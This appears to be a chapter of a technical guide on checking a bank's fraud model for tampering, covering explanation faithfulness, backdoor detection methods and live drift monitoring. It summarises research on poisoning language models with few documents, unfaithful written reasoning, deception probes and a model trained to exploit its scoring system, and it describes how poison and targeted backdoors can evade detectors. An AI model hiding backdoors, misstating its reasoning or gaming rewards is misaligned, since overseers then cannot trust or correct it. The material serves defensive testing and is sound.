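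The argument remains unsettled because Uddin and Aziz didn't test the more advanced interpretable models, such as the explainable boosting machine. This model learns a separate curve for each feature and adds the results, so a reviewer can inspect every curve. Uddin and Aziz suggest that such models may be preferable when a bank wants the lowest compliance risk, and leave the comparison to future work.

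Even an interpretable type of model can be unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model with hundreds or thousands of important features. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that made readable models opaque by replacing feature names with numbers. A bank that feeds embeddings of customers' payment histories into a scorecard would have the same problem. The bank should probably start with the most accurate model its reviewers can read, and move to a complex one only if the extra frauds caught justify the additional testing.

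### Explaining language models

An investigator learns less from attributions to input features when the model is a language model, such as the bank's assistant for searching old case notes. The inputs are words and fragments of words, which depend on one another for their meaning, so a high attribution for "not" in a forty-page file explains very little.

Attribution to whole passages is more useful. If the assistant says a merchant has a clean record and cites one case note, the bank can remove the note and ask again several times. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the note. But another passage may contain the same information, so the bank should also try removing passages together.

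Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, which are also called features. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the sum while others worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers checked their account by altering features and observing the effect on the output. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

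A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), trained one to recognise deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers in their tests. They did not consider this enough for a robust defence. A probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it. A better test of whether the model uses it is to change the activations in the direction the probe detects and see whether the answer changes.

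The easiest explanation to obtain is the reasoning that many models write out before answering. Chen and colleagues tested its faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse, so a bank can't assume these figures apply to the model it buys today. The bank can repeat the experiment by planting a misleading sentence in a test case file and checking whether the assistant's reasoning mentions it when the answer changes. Until it has done this, it should treat written reasoning as a lead for investigators, not as evidence of what the model did.

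### Checks on faithfulness

Before the bank relies on any method, it should check that the explanations depend on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image networks with random numbers, layer by layer. A random network has learned nothing, so a faithful explanation should change a great deal. With some methods, the highlighted parts of the image hardly changed. *SoK*, a 2022 study of explanation methods on security tasks by Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, recommends this check as one of eight numerical tests. The test measures the correlation between the attributions before and after the weights change.

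Adebayo and colleagues also retrained models on shuffled labels, a test that is easier for a bank with a tree-based model to run. The bank can shuffle the fraud flags, retrain, and explain the same payments again. If the explanations barely change, they describe the payments and not the model. Passing this test is not enough to show that a method is faithful, because a method can respond to the model and still misstate how much each input contributed.

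Deletion tests are more demanding. In the worked example, replacing the merchant code with typical values raises the tampered model's score from 0.05 to 0.50, which confirms that M is the main cause. Replacing the amount does not change the score. Over many payments, removing the features with the highest attributions should affect the score much more than removing the same number of features at random.

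Uddin and Aziz ran this kind of test using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraud above a random legitimate payment. Removing XGBoost's top five features lowered its AUC by 0.19, and removing the top fifteen lowered it by 0.29, so those features mattered. But when they kept only the top five, the AUC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. They treat a similar result of 0.49 for an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, as a sign of unfaithful explanations, but they don't apply the same standard to XGBoost. The LSTM's results are also erratic, since its AUC fell by 0.55 after they removed five features but by only 0.07 after they removed ten.

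The likely problem is that deleting features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that an image network's score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike those it was trained on. Keeping five of more than 400 features is an extreme case. The bank can reduce the problem by removing only a few features at a time and replacing them with values from similar real payments.

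The bank should run three separate tests of whether its explanations stay stable when repeated. It can explain the same payment again with the same model, which measures the explanation method's random variation. It can also repeat the explanation with a different sample of payments, or after retraining the model with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training.

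Uddin and Aziz compared feature rankings across 30 samples of 200 transactions using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. XGBoost scored 0.99 and the LSTM 0.50. A third model, which links transactions in a network, scored 1.00, but its ranking covered 64 internal numbers that no fraud analyst could interpret. A stable method isn't necessarily faithful, since one that always returned the same list would also score 1.

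Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on the same 30,000 credit-card accounts, changing only the random seed, in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between the models' feature rankings, was 0.98, and the customer's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models. But one mid-ranked feature took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st out of 79. A bank that looked only at the overall figure would miss this variation. If a merchant's reputation is a mid-ranked feature in the fraud model, a large move in its rank could be due to chance. The bank should retrain the model several times on the same data with different seeds to learn each feature's normal range before it sets a threshold for attribution drift.

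Changes in data preparation can have a similar effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* examines the effect of grouping one continuous feature, such as age, into bands without changing the classifier. The predicted class changed in only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of cases, depending on the setup. But in 45 to 94 per cent of cases, the SHAP attributions changed a lot while the class stayed the same. An engineer who rounds payment amounts could therefore change the attributions in a way that looks like tampering, so the bank should store the version of each feature definition with the attributions.

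**Agreement between methods.** Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the methods disagreed, which they called the "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

Later studies also found differences between explanation methods. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features on a credit-risk task but ranked features in a different order, with LIME's top feature eleventh under SHAP. Uddin and Aziz found a correlation of 0.49 between two versions of SHAP applied to the same LSTM. Bhusal and colleagues tested eight methods on a malicious-PDF detector that was 99.6 per cent accurate, and found that LIME and SHAP shared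 only three of their top ten features.

Agreement between methods isn't strong evidence if they are closely related. In the PDF test, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT gave identical lists, but Sarpong and Commey explain that one version of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients mathematically, so the match adds little. SHAP and a deletion test would be a better pair for the bank. When two methods disagree, the bank should first give them the same reference payments and the same rule for missing features, then check whether they still disagree.

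Asking an expert to choose between explanations is risky. Bhusal and colleagues showed the PDF results to a security specialist with more than ten years' experience, who would use only the methods that ranked a particular image-related feature first. In a test on server logs, another expert was surprised that several methods gave the most weight to one routine event. The explanations may have been wrong, or the model may have relied on that event. If the bank rejects every explanation that conflicts with an expert's expectations, it will also reject the faithful explanation of a tampered model.

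Testing an explanation method on a model whose important features are already known avoids relying on anyone's expectations. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple models that used at most ten features for any input, and LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features. The bank can run the same kind of test on the tampered copy of the fraud model that it trains to test its release check. If SHAP doesn't give the planted merchant code a large attribution on the affected payments, the bank shouldn't expect it to reveal a real attack of that kind. Even if a method passes, a determined attacker can still evade it by building a model whose explanations look harmless.

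## Looking for tampering before a model is released

Each week the bank must decide whether to replace its current fraud model with the newly trained one. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a gated approval before release that combines automated evaluation with manual review. To look for tampering at this gate, the bank can inspect the training data, compare the new model's attributions with those of the last approved model, scan the new model for backdoors, and then block or release it.

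### The release check in order

The data inspection begins before training. The pipeline has already checked the labels and each source's share of the records by then, but it can also count each merchant's new records and fraud flags. If a shop's undisputed purchases rise from 20 to 300 in a week, someone should find out why, though the shop may just have opened a website. Some methods for finding poisoned records examine how a trained model processes its training data, so the bank has to inspect the data again after training.

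The comparison of attributions uses the fixed set of 10,000 past payments and the limit on attribution drift. An overall average can hide a change that affects one shop. Suppose five of the 10,000 payments were made at the criminal group's shop, and tampering moves the merchant code's attribution by 0.233 on each of them. The average over all payments moves by only about 0.0001. If the shop's merchant category has 50 payments in the set, the average for that category moves by 0.023, which is much easier to notice.

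Grouping the payments also produces more false alarms. With 400 merchant categories and 30 features, the bank makes 12,000 comparisons a week. If each comparison exceeds its limit by chance once in 1,000 weeks, the bank will get about 12 false alarms a week. A reviewer could look at the few largest changes. The pipeline could block a release only when a change is larger than any the bank has seen between clean models trained with different random seeds.

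The backdoor scan comes next because it usually needs the most computation. If the model passes every step, the pipeline signs it. Otherwise, the old model stays in service while someone investigates. A week's delay probably does little harm, but a month's delay may do more as fraudsters change their habits.

The bank should also forbid staff from repeatedly retraining a blocked model with new random seeds to get a version that passes. If a check misses a certain kind of tampering 10 per cent of the time, three independent attempts give that tampering a 27 per cent chance of getting through.

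### Activation clustering

Research on detecting backdoors largely began with three methods from 2018 and 2019. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) relies on the idea that a network can give a poisoned example and a normal one the same label for different reasons. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a sticker to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained network recognises a real speed limit sign by its usual features, but it recognises the poisoned picture by the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. This difference should be visible in the network's activations.

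They assumed that the attacker could change some of the training data, including its labels, but not the training procedure or the finished model. The defender needs all the training data but no trusted, clean dataset. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
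3. Separate the examples by class and compress each one's activations to ten numbers.
4. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns every example to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

K-means returns two clusters even for clean data, so the last step is to decide whether the class has been poisoned. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to do this. One uses the sizes of the clusters. When they poisoned 15 per cent of a digit class, the clusters held 15 and 85 per cent of the examples, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30 to 70. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

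The most reliable way to check a suspect cluster for poison was to retrain the network without it and have the new network classify its examples. The score was the number of examples that kept their label divided by the number that went to the most common other class. A score below 1 suggests poison. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13, and clean ones scored 3.5 or more.

They planted a backdoor in each of three datasets and measured how accurately the clusters separated poisoned from clean examples:

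| Training data | Trigger | Attacker's label | Poisoned share (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Inverted pixels in one corner | The next digit | 10 | 99.97 |
| Road signs | Sticky note on a stop sign | Speed limit | 15 and 33 | 100 |
| Film reviews | Invented signature after a positive review | Negative | 10 | 100 |

Clustering the raw digit images instead of the network's activations was only 58.6 per cent accurate, so using the activations greatly improved accuracy. A reviewer could also inspect the clusters for signs of tampering. In the film reviews, the smaller cluster held 479 supposedly negative reviews whose most typical words included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature.

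These tests suited the method because the attacker controlled a tenth or more of a class and used a conspicuous trigger. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores for image sets with and without backdoor samples overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets that contained backdoor samples.

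Planted payments would be hard to detect in the fraud model. A few hundred among ten million would probably end up inside one of two large natural groups, such as online and in-person payments. The criminal group's purchases at its own shop are also real and correctly flagged as undisputed, so a model retrained without them might still classify them as legitimate. If the bank uses a tree-based model, which has no hidden layer to examine, it could cluster each payment's list of attributions instead, but it would have to test whether that works.

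### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also looks for poisoned examples in a network's internal activity, but it scores each example instead of dividing a class in two. It assumes that the attacker knows the network's design and training algorithm and can corrupt the data but does not train the model. The defender has to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples.

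The defender trains the network and takes each example's representation, its list of activations in a late layer. For each class, the defender subtracts the average representation and finds v, the direction in which the representations vary most. The outlier score of example i is

τᵢ = ((Rᵢ − R̄) · v)²

Here Rᵢ is the example's representation and R̄ is the class average. A trigger is a strong clue to the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it, and the poisoned examples end up far from the average along v. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed limit on poisoned examples, and retrains the model from scratch.

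Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, an X or an L. Four of their runs with 250 poisoned images gave these results, where the attack's success is the share of marked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's label:

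| Attacker's label | Success before removal (%) | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining (%) | Network trained on clean data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Cat | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 89.8 | 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

In the bird run, the method missed 57 poisoned images, but these were too few to install the backdoor again. A defender may therefore not need to find every poisoned record.

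The method removes examples from every class because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. The networks still classified about 92 to 93 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Losing clean examples could be more serious for a fraud model, because the most unusual legitimate payments are the examples a bank most needs if it is to avoid declining similar ones.

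Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups:

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The left side is the squared distance between the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. To meet the condition, the averages must be about 11σ apart at 5 per cent poison, 24σ at 1 per cent and 245σ at 0.01 per cent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may succeed at shorter distances. Still, the formula shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

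Attackers may need to poison only a small share of the training data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) examines models that process computer code. In its experiments, every attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time, even with 1 per cent of the training data poisoned. The paper also found that the attacks could mislead developers into preferring the poisoned model. A bank that trains several candidates and releases the one with the best test results could therefore choose the tampered one.

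An attacker who knows about a detector can often design poisoned data that the detector misses. For example, in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), a detection method called spectral signatures found no poisoned images in most tests.

### Neural Cleanse

A team that buys a model or downloads its weights may never see the training data. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes a scan that doesn't require that data. The defender needs the model, some correctly labelled clean examples and enough computing power. The scan assumes that the attacker has infected only a minority of the classes and that the trigger is small and works on inputs from any other class.

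Making a model classify pictures of every other road sign as "speed limit" should take large changes to each picture, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has planted a backdoor for that class. For each class, the scan searches for the smallest patch that makes the model choose that class. It then checks whether one of these patches is unusually small.

To apply a patch to an image x, the scan computes

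x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Δ holds the patch's colours, and the mask m states how strongly the patch covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The search then minimises

error(x′, target class) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to the target class, and the second is small when the patch covers little of the image. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ so that the patch changed the model's answer for more than 99 per cent of clean images.

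Suppose the scan finds these patch sizes for a model with nine classes:

20, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 104, 106, 108

The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 8, 5, 2, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and their median is 5. Multiplying by 1.4826 gives 7.41. This constant makes the median distance comparable with a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The outlier score of the smallest patch is therefore

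(100 − 20) / 7.41 = 10.8

Wang and colleagues treat any small patch with a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor, so this class would fail. The next smallest patch, at 92, scores 1.1. Medians suit this task because one extreme value hardly moves them. With the mean and standard deviation, the smallest patch would score only 2.8, because it would lower the mean and raise the standard deviation.

Wang and colleagues tested the scan on six infected image models and clean versions of each. The models recognised digits, road signs or faces and had between 10 and 2,622 classes. In the four models they infected themselves, the trigger was a white square covering about 1 per cent of the image, and they poisoned 10 to 20 per cent of the training data. All six infected models scored above 3 and all the clean ones below 2.

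In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the scan flagged the infected class but also 23 uninfected ones. With a threshold of 2, chance alone would produce about 29 false alarms if the patch sizes followed a normal distribution, so a model with many classes needs a stricter threshold. The full scan took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unlikely classes early.

A reconstructed patch may not match the attacker's trigger. In two face-recognition models that other researchers had infected, the reconstructed patch was far smaller than the original trigger and appeared in a different part of the image. A working patch also doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse produced a patch with near-perfect success for "airplane", a class that nobody had poisoned, and the patch looked like an airplane.

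The outlier score can't work on the fraud model as it stands, because the model has only two classes. The median of two patch sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it and always score 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The bank could instead measure the smallest change that makes the new model label clear fraud "legitimate", and compare it with the same measurement for eight approved releases. If the new model needed a change of size 20 and the others needed 92 to 108, the new model would score 10.8 by the same calculation.

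The bank would also have to limit which features the search may change. If the search can change a payment to a small amount at the customer's usual supermarket, it can make almost any payment look legitimate, for the same reason that an airplane patch makes a picture look like an airplane. A tree-based model would need a different search because it has no useful gradients.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

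The early detectors were tested on attacks that poisoned 5 to 33 per cent of a class or dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker may need to poison a far smaller share of the data to plant a backdoor in a language model.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

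With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

The researchers also continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. The fine-tuned model rarely responded to phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who guesses almost correctly may still miss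 the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues tested attacks, not detectors, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. It is unclear whether a fixed number of records would also be enough for a fraud model, which is much smaller and learns from tables. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on percentages alone. If the bank trains on ten million payments, 250 planted records are 0.0025 per cent of the data, far too few to trigger a rule that allows each source's share to move by two percentage points. The formula for spectral signatures would guarantee detection of such a small share only if the averages were about 490σ apart.

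### Explaining a model or testing its behaviour

Only some of these methods explain anything. Neural Cleanse is mainly a behavioural test, since it changes inputs until the output changes. The patch it reconstructs can help a reviewer understand the backdoor, but the scan flags the model because the patch is small. Retraining without a suspect cluster is also a behavioural test.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures flag examples using statistics on the model's internal activations, but they don't show what the activations mean. A person then looks at the flagged examples and explains them. Such a detector can therefore be useful to the bank even if nobody can interpret the activations.

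NeuronInspect, a detector described in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), does use explanations. It creates heatmaps showing which parts of an image influenced the output, measures properties such as their sparsity and smoothness, and looks for outliers with the same median-based score as Neural Cleanse. The paper describes it as faster and better at detection than Neural Cleanse. This somewhat weakens the earlier argument that attributions are weak evidence of a backdoor because they look ordinary on ordinary payments. At least in image networks, a backdoor may slightly change many explanations in ways software can measure, even if a person would see nothing odd in a single heatmap.

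*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, compared the two approaches on a language model. Researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods that included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and examining its internal features. The fourth team, which failed, could send the model questions but had no access to its weights or training data. An exercise with four teams and one model can't show which method is best, but it suggests that a bank should ask a supplier for more than permission to query a model.

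### Defences that interfere with each other

If a bank uses several of these methods, one may weaken another. Sharma and colleagues built Landseer, a system that runs combinations of defences through the same pipeline and compares the results. They surveyed 35 published defences, but many had no public code or no longer ran. They tested 11 tools in more than 700 combinations.

Defences that act before or during training affected other tools in more than 95 per cent of their combinations. The effect can be good or bad, and it can depend on timing. Combining adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, with the removal of outliers before training improved the scores of both defences. Repairing the model after training conflicted with adversarial training.

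The order of steps can matter even within one stage. Some teams train a model to give a secret response, called a watermark, that lets them prove ownership later. When the pipeline also included certain later defences, removing outliers before adding the watermark gave better results than removing them afterwards. This is probably because a watermark can work like a backdoor, with its own trigger in the training data, which outlier removal may delete. A backdoor scan may also flag the owner's watermark, so the people who review alerts need to know that it exists.

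Adversarial training and removing outliers before training also made the explanations in Landseer's tests less accurate. Other researchers had predicted in an earlier study that adversarial training would not conflict with explanations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the conclusions may differ because the two studies used different explanation methods, data and models.

The experiments used one small image network and one collection of photographs, and left out four tools because they were built for tabular data. The bank therefore can't use the results to choose which defences to combine, but they are a good reason to test the whole pipeline together. For example, if the bank starts removing outliers, it should repeat its faithfulness tests and remeasure the normal range of attribution drift. Otherwise, the next release may fail these checks because of the new defence rather than tampering.

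### Planting a known backdoor

The bank can test how well its release check detects tampering by planting a harmless backdoor in a test copy of the fraud model. Someone outside the team that runs the check should choose the trigger and keep it secret. The trigger could be, for example, a late-night payment to a rare type of merchant for an amount ending in 37 cents. The tester adds invented payments to the training data that contain the trigger and signs of fraud but are labeled legitimate, then trains the copy in a separate environment that cannot sign or release models.

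The tester first has to confirm that the backdoor works. The copy should approve new fraudulent payments that contain the trigger, reject similar ones that don't, and have normal recall and precision on everything else. Planting a backdoor can fail, as it did when Chen and colleagues tried to install their road-sign backdoor by poisoning 10 per cent of the class or less. If the backdoor doesn't work, a clean scan doesn't show whether the check can detect one that does.

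The copy then goes through all four steps of the check, and the tester records which steps, if any, would have blocked it. The remaining steps should still run after one has blocked the copy. Otherwise, if the record counts always catch the planted payments first, the bank might never learn that its backdoor scan finds nothing.

A single conspicuous backdoor is too easy a test. The tester should vary the number of planted records, perhaps from 50 to 5,000, and use triggers that involve different features. Some copies should be poisoned through the partner's feed and others through the bank's own transactions, because the two sources differ in their labels and data checks. The tester can also build a copy that is poisoned slowly over several simulated months, which leaves no rare trigger for a scan to reconstruct. The bank can then state the smallest amount of each kind of tampering that its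 check reliably finds.

Measuring a low miss rate takes many copies. If the check catches all of 20 similar copies, the bank can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses fewer than 14 per cent of such backdoors. With 60 copies, the limit falls to about 5 per cent. Training 60 copies is practical for a small fraud model but not for a large language model, where a team might instead fine-tune a few copies with different triggers.

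The bank should run clean copies through the same check to measure false alarms. Suppose one release in 500 has been tampered with, and the check blocks 90 per cent of tampered models and 4 per cent of clean ones. Over 500 releases, or ten years, it would wrongly block about 20 models and correctly block at most one. Staff would soon expect every block to be a mistake. Planting a backdoor in a test copy a few times a year, without warning the reviewers, would show whether they still investigate properly. The person who planted it must be reachable, so that the exercise stops before anyone withdraws a working model or accuses the partner of sending bad data.

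## Monitoring a deployed model and investigating an alert

The release check tests each model once, on past payments. A model that passes can still go wrong in use, because thieves disguise their payments and a payment may trigger a backdoor that the check missed. The bank therefore has to monitor the model while it scores live payments, and it needs a way to find the cause of an alert.

### Attribution drift on live payments

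The release check tests for attribution drift by running different models on the same payments. A live monitor instead runs one model on a changing stream of payments, and the bank has to make five choices to set it up.

The baseline is the set of attributions the bank treats as normal. Amazon SageMaker Clarify, a monitoring tool in Amazon's cloud, compares live attributions with those on the training data, according to AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. Using the training data as the baseline is risky for a model the bank retrains every week. If someone has poisoned this week's training data so that the model relies on merchant codes, it relies on them for both the training data and live payments, so the comparison shows no drift. The signed reference model from the release check gives a safer baseline.

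The window is the period over which the monitor averages. A one-day window reveals a change by the next morning, but people shop differently on Sundays and Mondays, so the bank should compare each day with the same day in earlier weeks. A window that spans two releases is hard to interpret because it mixes data from two models.

The sample has to be large enough to give a stable average. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) ranks a fraud model's 79 features by their average absolute SHAP value on 2,000 random transactions. Absolute values keep positive and negative attributions from cancelling out. If the merchant code's absolute SHAP value has a standard deviation of 0.10 across payments, the standard error of its average is about 0.002 for 2,000 payments and 0.01 for 100. Some features in that model had no attribution because most sending accounts appeared only once. If a feature with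 a baseline of zero starts to affect predictions, someone should investigate the cause.

The remaining choices are a distance measure, which turns the difference from the baseline into one number, and a threshold at which the monitor alerts staff.

### Amazon's ranking score

SageMaker Clarify measures the difference with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, a score that researchers also use to judge search engines. It ranks the features by their live attributions and checks whether the features that mattered most in the baseline still come first:

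DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

iDCG = Σ a(fᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / iDCG

Here, a is a feature's importance in the baseline, f′ᵢ is the feature in place i of the live ranking, and fᵢ is the feature in place i of the baseline ranking. A score of 1 means that the order hasn't changed. Clarify raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

Suppose the fraud model's baseline importances are 0.50 for the amount, 0.30 for the country, 0.15 for the hour and 0.05 for the merchant. Then

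iDCG = 0.50/1 + 0.30/1.585 + 0.15/2 + 0.05/2.322 = 0.786

If the merchant moves to first place and the others keep their order,

DCG = 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.30/2 + 0.15/2.322 = 0.580

The score is 0.580/0.786 = 0.74, so the alert fires. In a similar AWS example, the order of three features reverses completely and the score is 0.69.

Smaller changes can pass unnoticed:

| Live order | Score | Alert |
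|---|---|---|
| Amount, country, hour, merchant | 1.00 | No |
| Amount, merchant, country, hour | 0.95 | No |
| Country, amount, hour, merchant | 0.91 | No |
| Merchant, amount, country, hour | 0.74 | Yes |

The merchant feature can rise from last place to second in importance, or the top two features can swap places, without triggering an alert. The size of the live attributions also doesn't affect the score as long as their order stays the same. If the importances became 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the merchant feature would be more than four times as important as before, but the score would still be 1.

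The bank can cover this gap by setting a limit for each feature. According to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*, Clarify publishes each feature's average SHAP value separately. Its drift reports support only SHAP, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. A team that prefers integrated gradients would therefore have to build its own monitor. As with the release check, the bank should base the threshold on its own history instead of the 0.90 default.

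### Backdoors that affect few payments

Like the release check, a live monitor can miss a backdoor if it averages over all payments. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, and the backdoor affects all 1,000 payments at the criminal group's shop. On those payments the merchant code makes up 90 per cent of the total attribution, and on all others 5 per cent. The overall average is then

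0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.051

The merchant stays in last place and the ranking score stays at 1. Smaller groups of payments show more:

| Payments in the average | Number per day | Merchant's share | Merchant's place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | Fourth | 1.00 |
| The shop's merchant category | 4,000 | 0.26 | Second | 0.95 |
| The shop | 1,000 | 0.90 | First | 0.74 |

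The importance of the merchant code within the merchant category has risen fivefold, but the ranking score does not trigger an alert. A limit on the merchant's share would trigger one.

The monitor also has to sample by group. A random sample of 2,000 payments would contain about two from the shop and eight from its category, too few for a useful average. The bank could take 100 payments from every category, and from every shop that has that many. Smaller shops would need a longer sampling period. Monitoring more groups also means more alarms triggered by chance, as with the release check.

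Grouping by merchant doesn't help if the trigger, such as an amount ending in 37 cents, is spread across many shops. The bank can instead count the payments for which one feature makes up more than 80 per cent of the attribution. If a million payments normally include 100 of these, a backdoor that adds another 1,000 raises the count elevenfold, wherever the payments took place. This count requires computing attributions for every payment, so the method suits tree-based models best.

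### Detecting manipulated inputs

A monitor can also use attributions to check a single input for tampering. In theory, when someone alters an input to fool a model, the attributions for the model's wrong answer will be unusual.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, tested this on two image networks. They calculated SHAP values for the neurons just before the output, because these neurons respond to features larger than single pixels. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, this gave 640 values per image, one for each pairing of 64 neurons and ten classes. They then trained a separate network to recognise manipulated images from these values alone.

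Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966 on the photographs and 0.967 on handwritten digits, so it nearly always ranked a manipulated image above a normal one. When they left each kind of attack out of the training in turn and tested the detector on it, the AUC was 0.965 on the photographs and 0.973 on the digits, which suggests that the detector had learned something the attacks share. But none of these attacks was designed to evade the detector. Fidel and colleagues leave attacks of that kind to future work and note that they would be hard to design, because an attacker can't calculate gradients through SHAP in the usual way.

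Network traffic resembles payment data more than photographs do. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) studied a model that recognises malicious traffic among internet-connected devices. To detect traffic manipulated to fool the model, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it only on the attributions of unmanipulated traffic, so it rebuilds unusual attributions badly, and a large error raises an alert.

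They compared it with a detector they had trained on manipulated inputs. Projected gradient descent, one of their three attacks, is FGSM repeated in small steps.

| Inputs (10,000 of each) | Errors with SHAP | Errors with comparison detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unmanipulated, wrongly flagged | 45 | 265 |
| FGSM, missed | 52 | 1,023 |
| Projected gradient descent, missed | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool, missed | 96 | 3,351 |

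I would want someone to repeat this experiment before a bank relied on it. The preprint lists identical SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool on all 39 features, although the two attacks alter inputs in different ways, so at least one column is probably a mistake. It also describes training the detector only on the attributions of malicious traffic, so it is unclear whether ordinary traffic would cause more false alarms. The only limit it states on the attacks is the size of the change, so some altered records may have been impossible, such as one with a value of 0.3 in a yes-or-no field. A detector can recognise such records without learning much about attackers.

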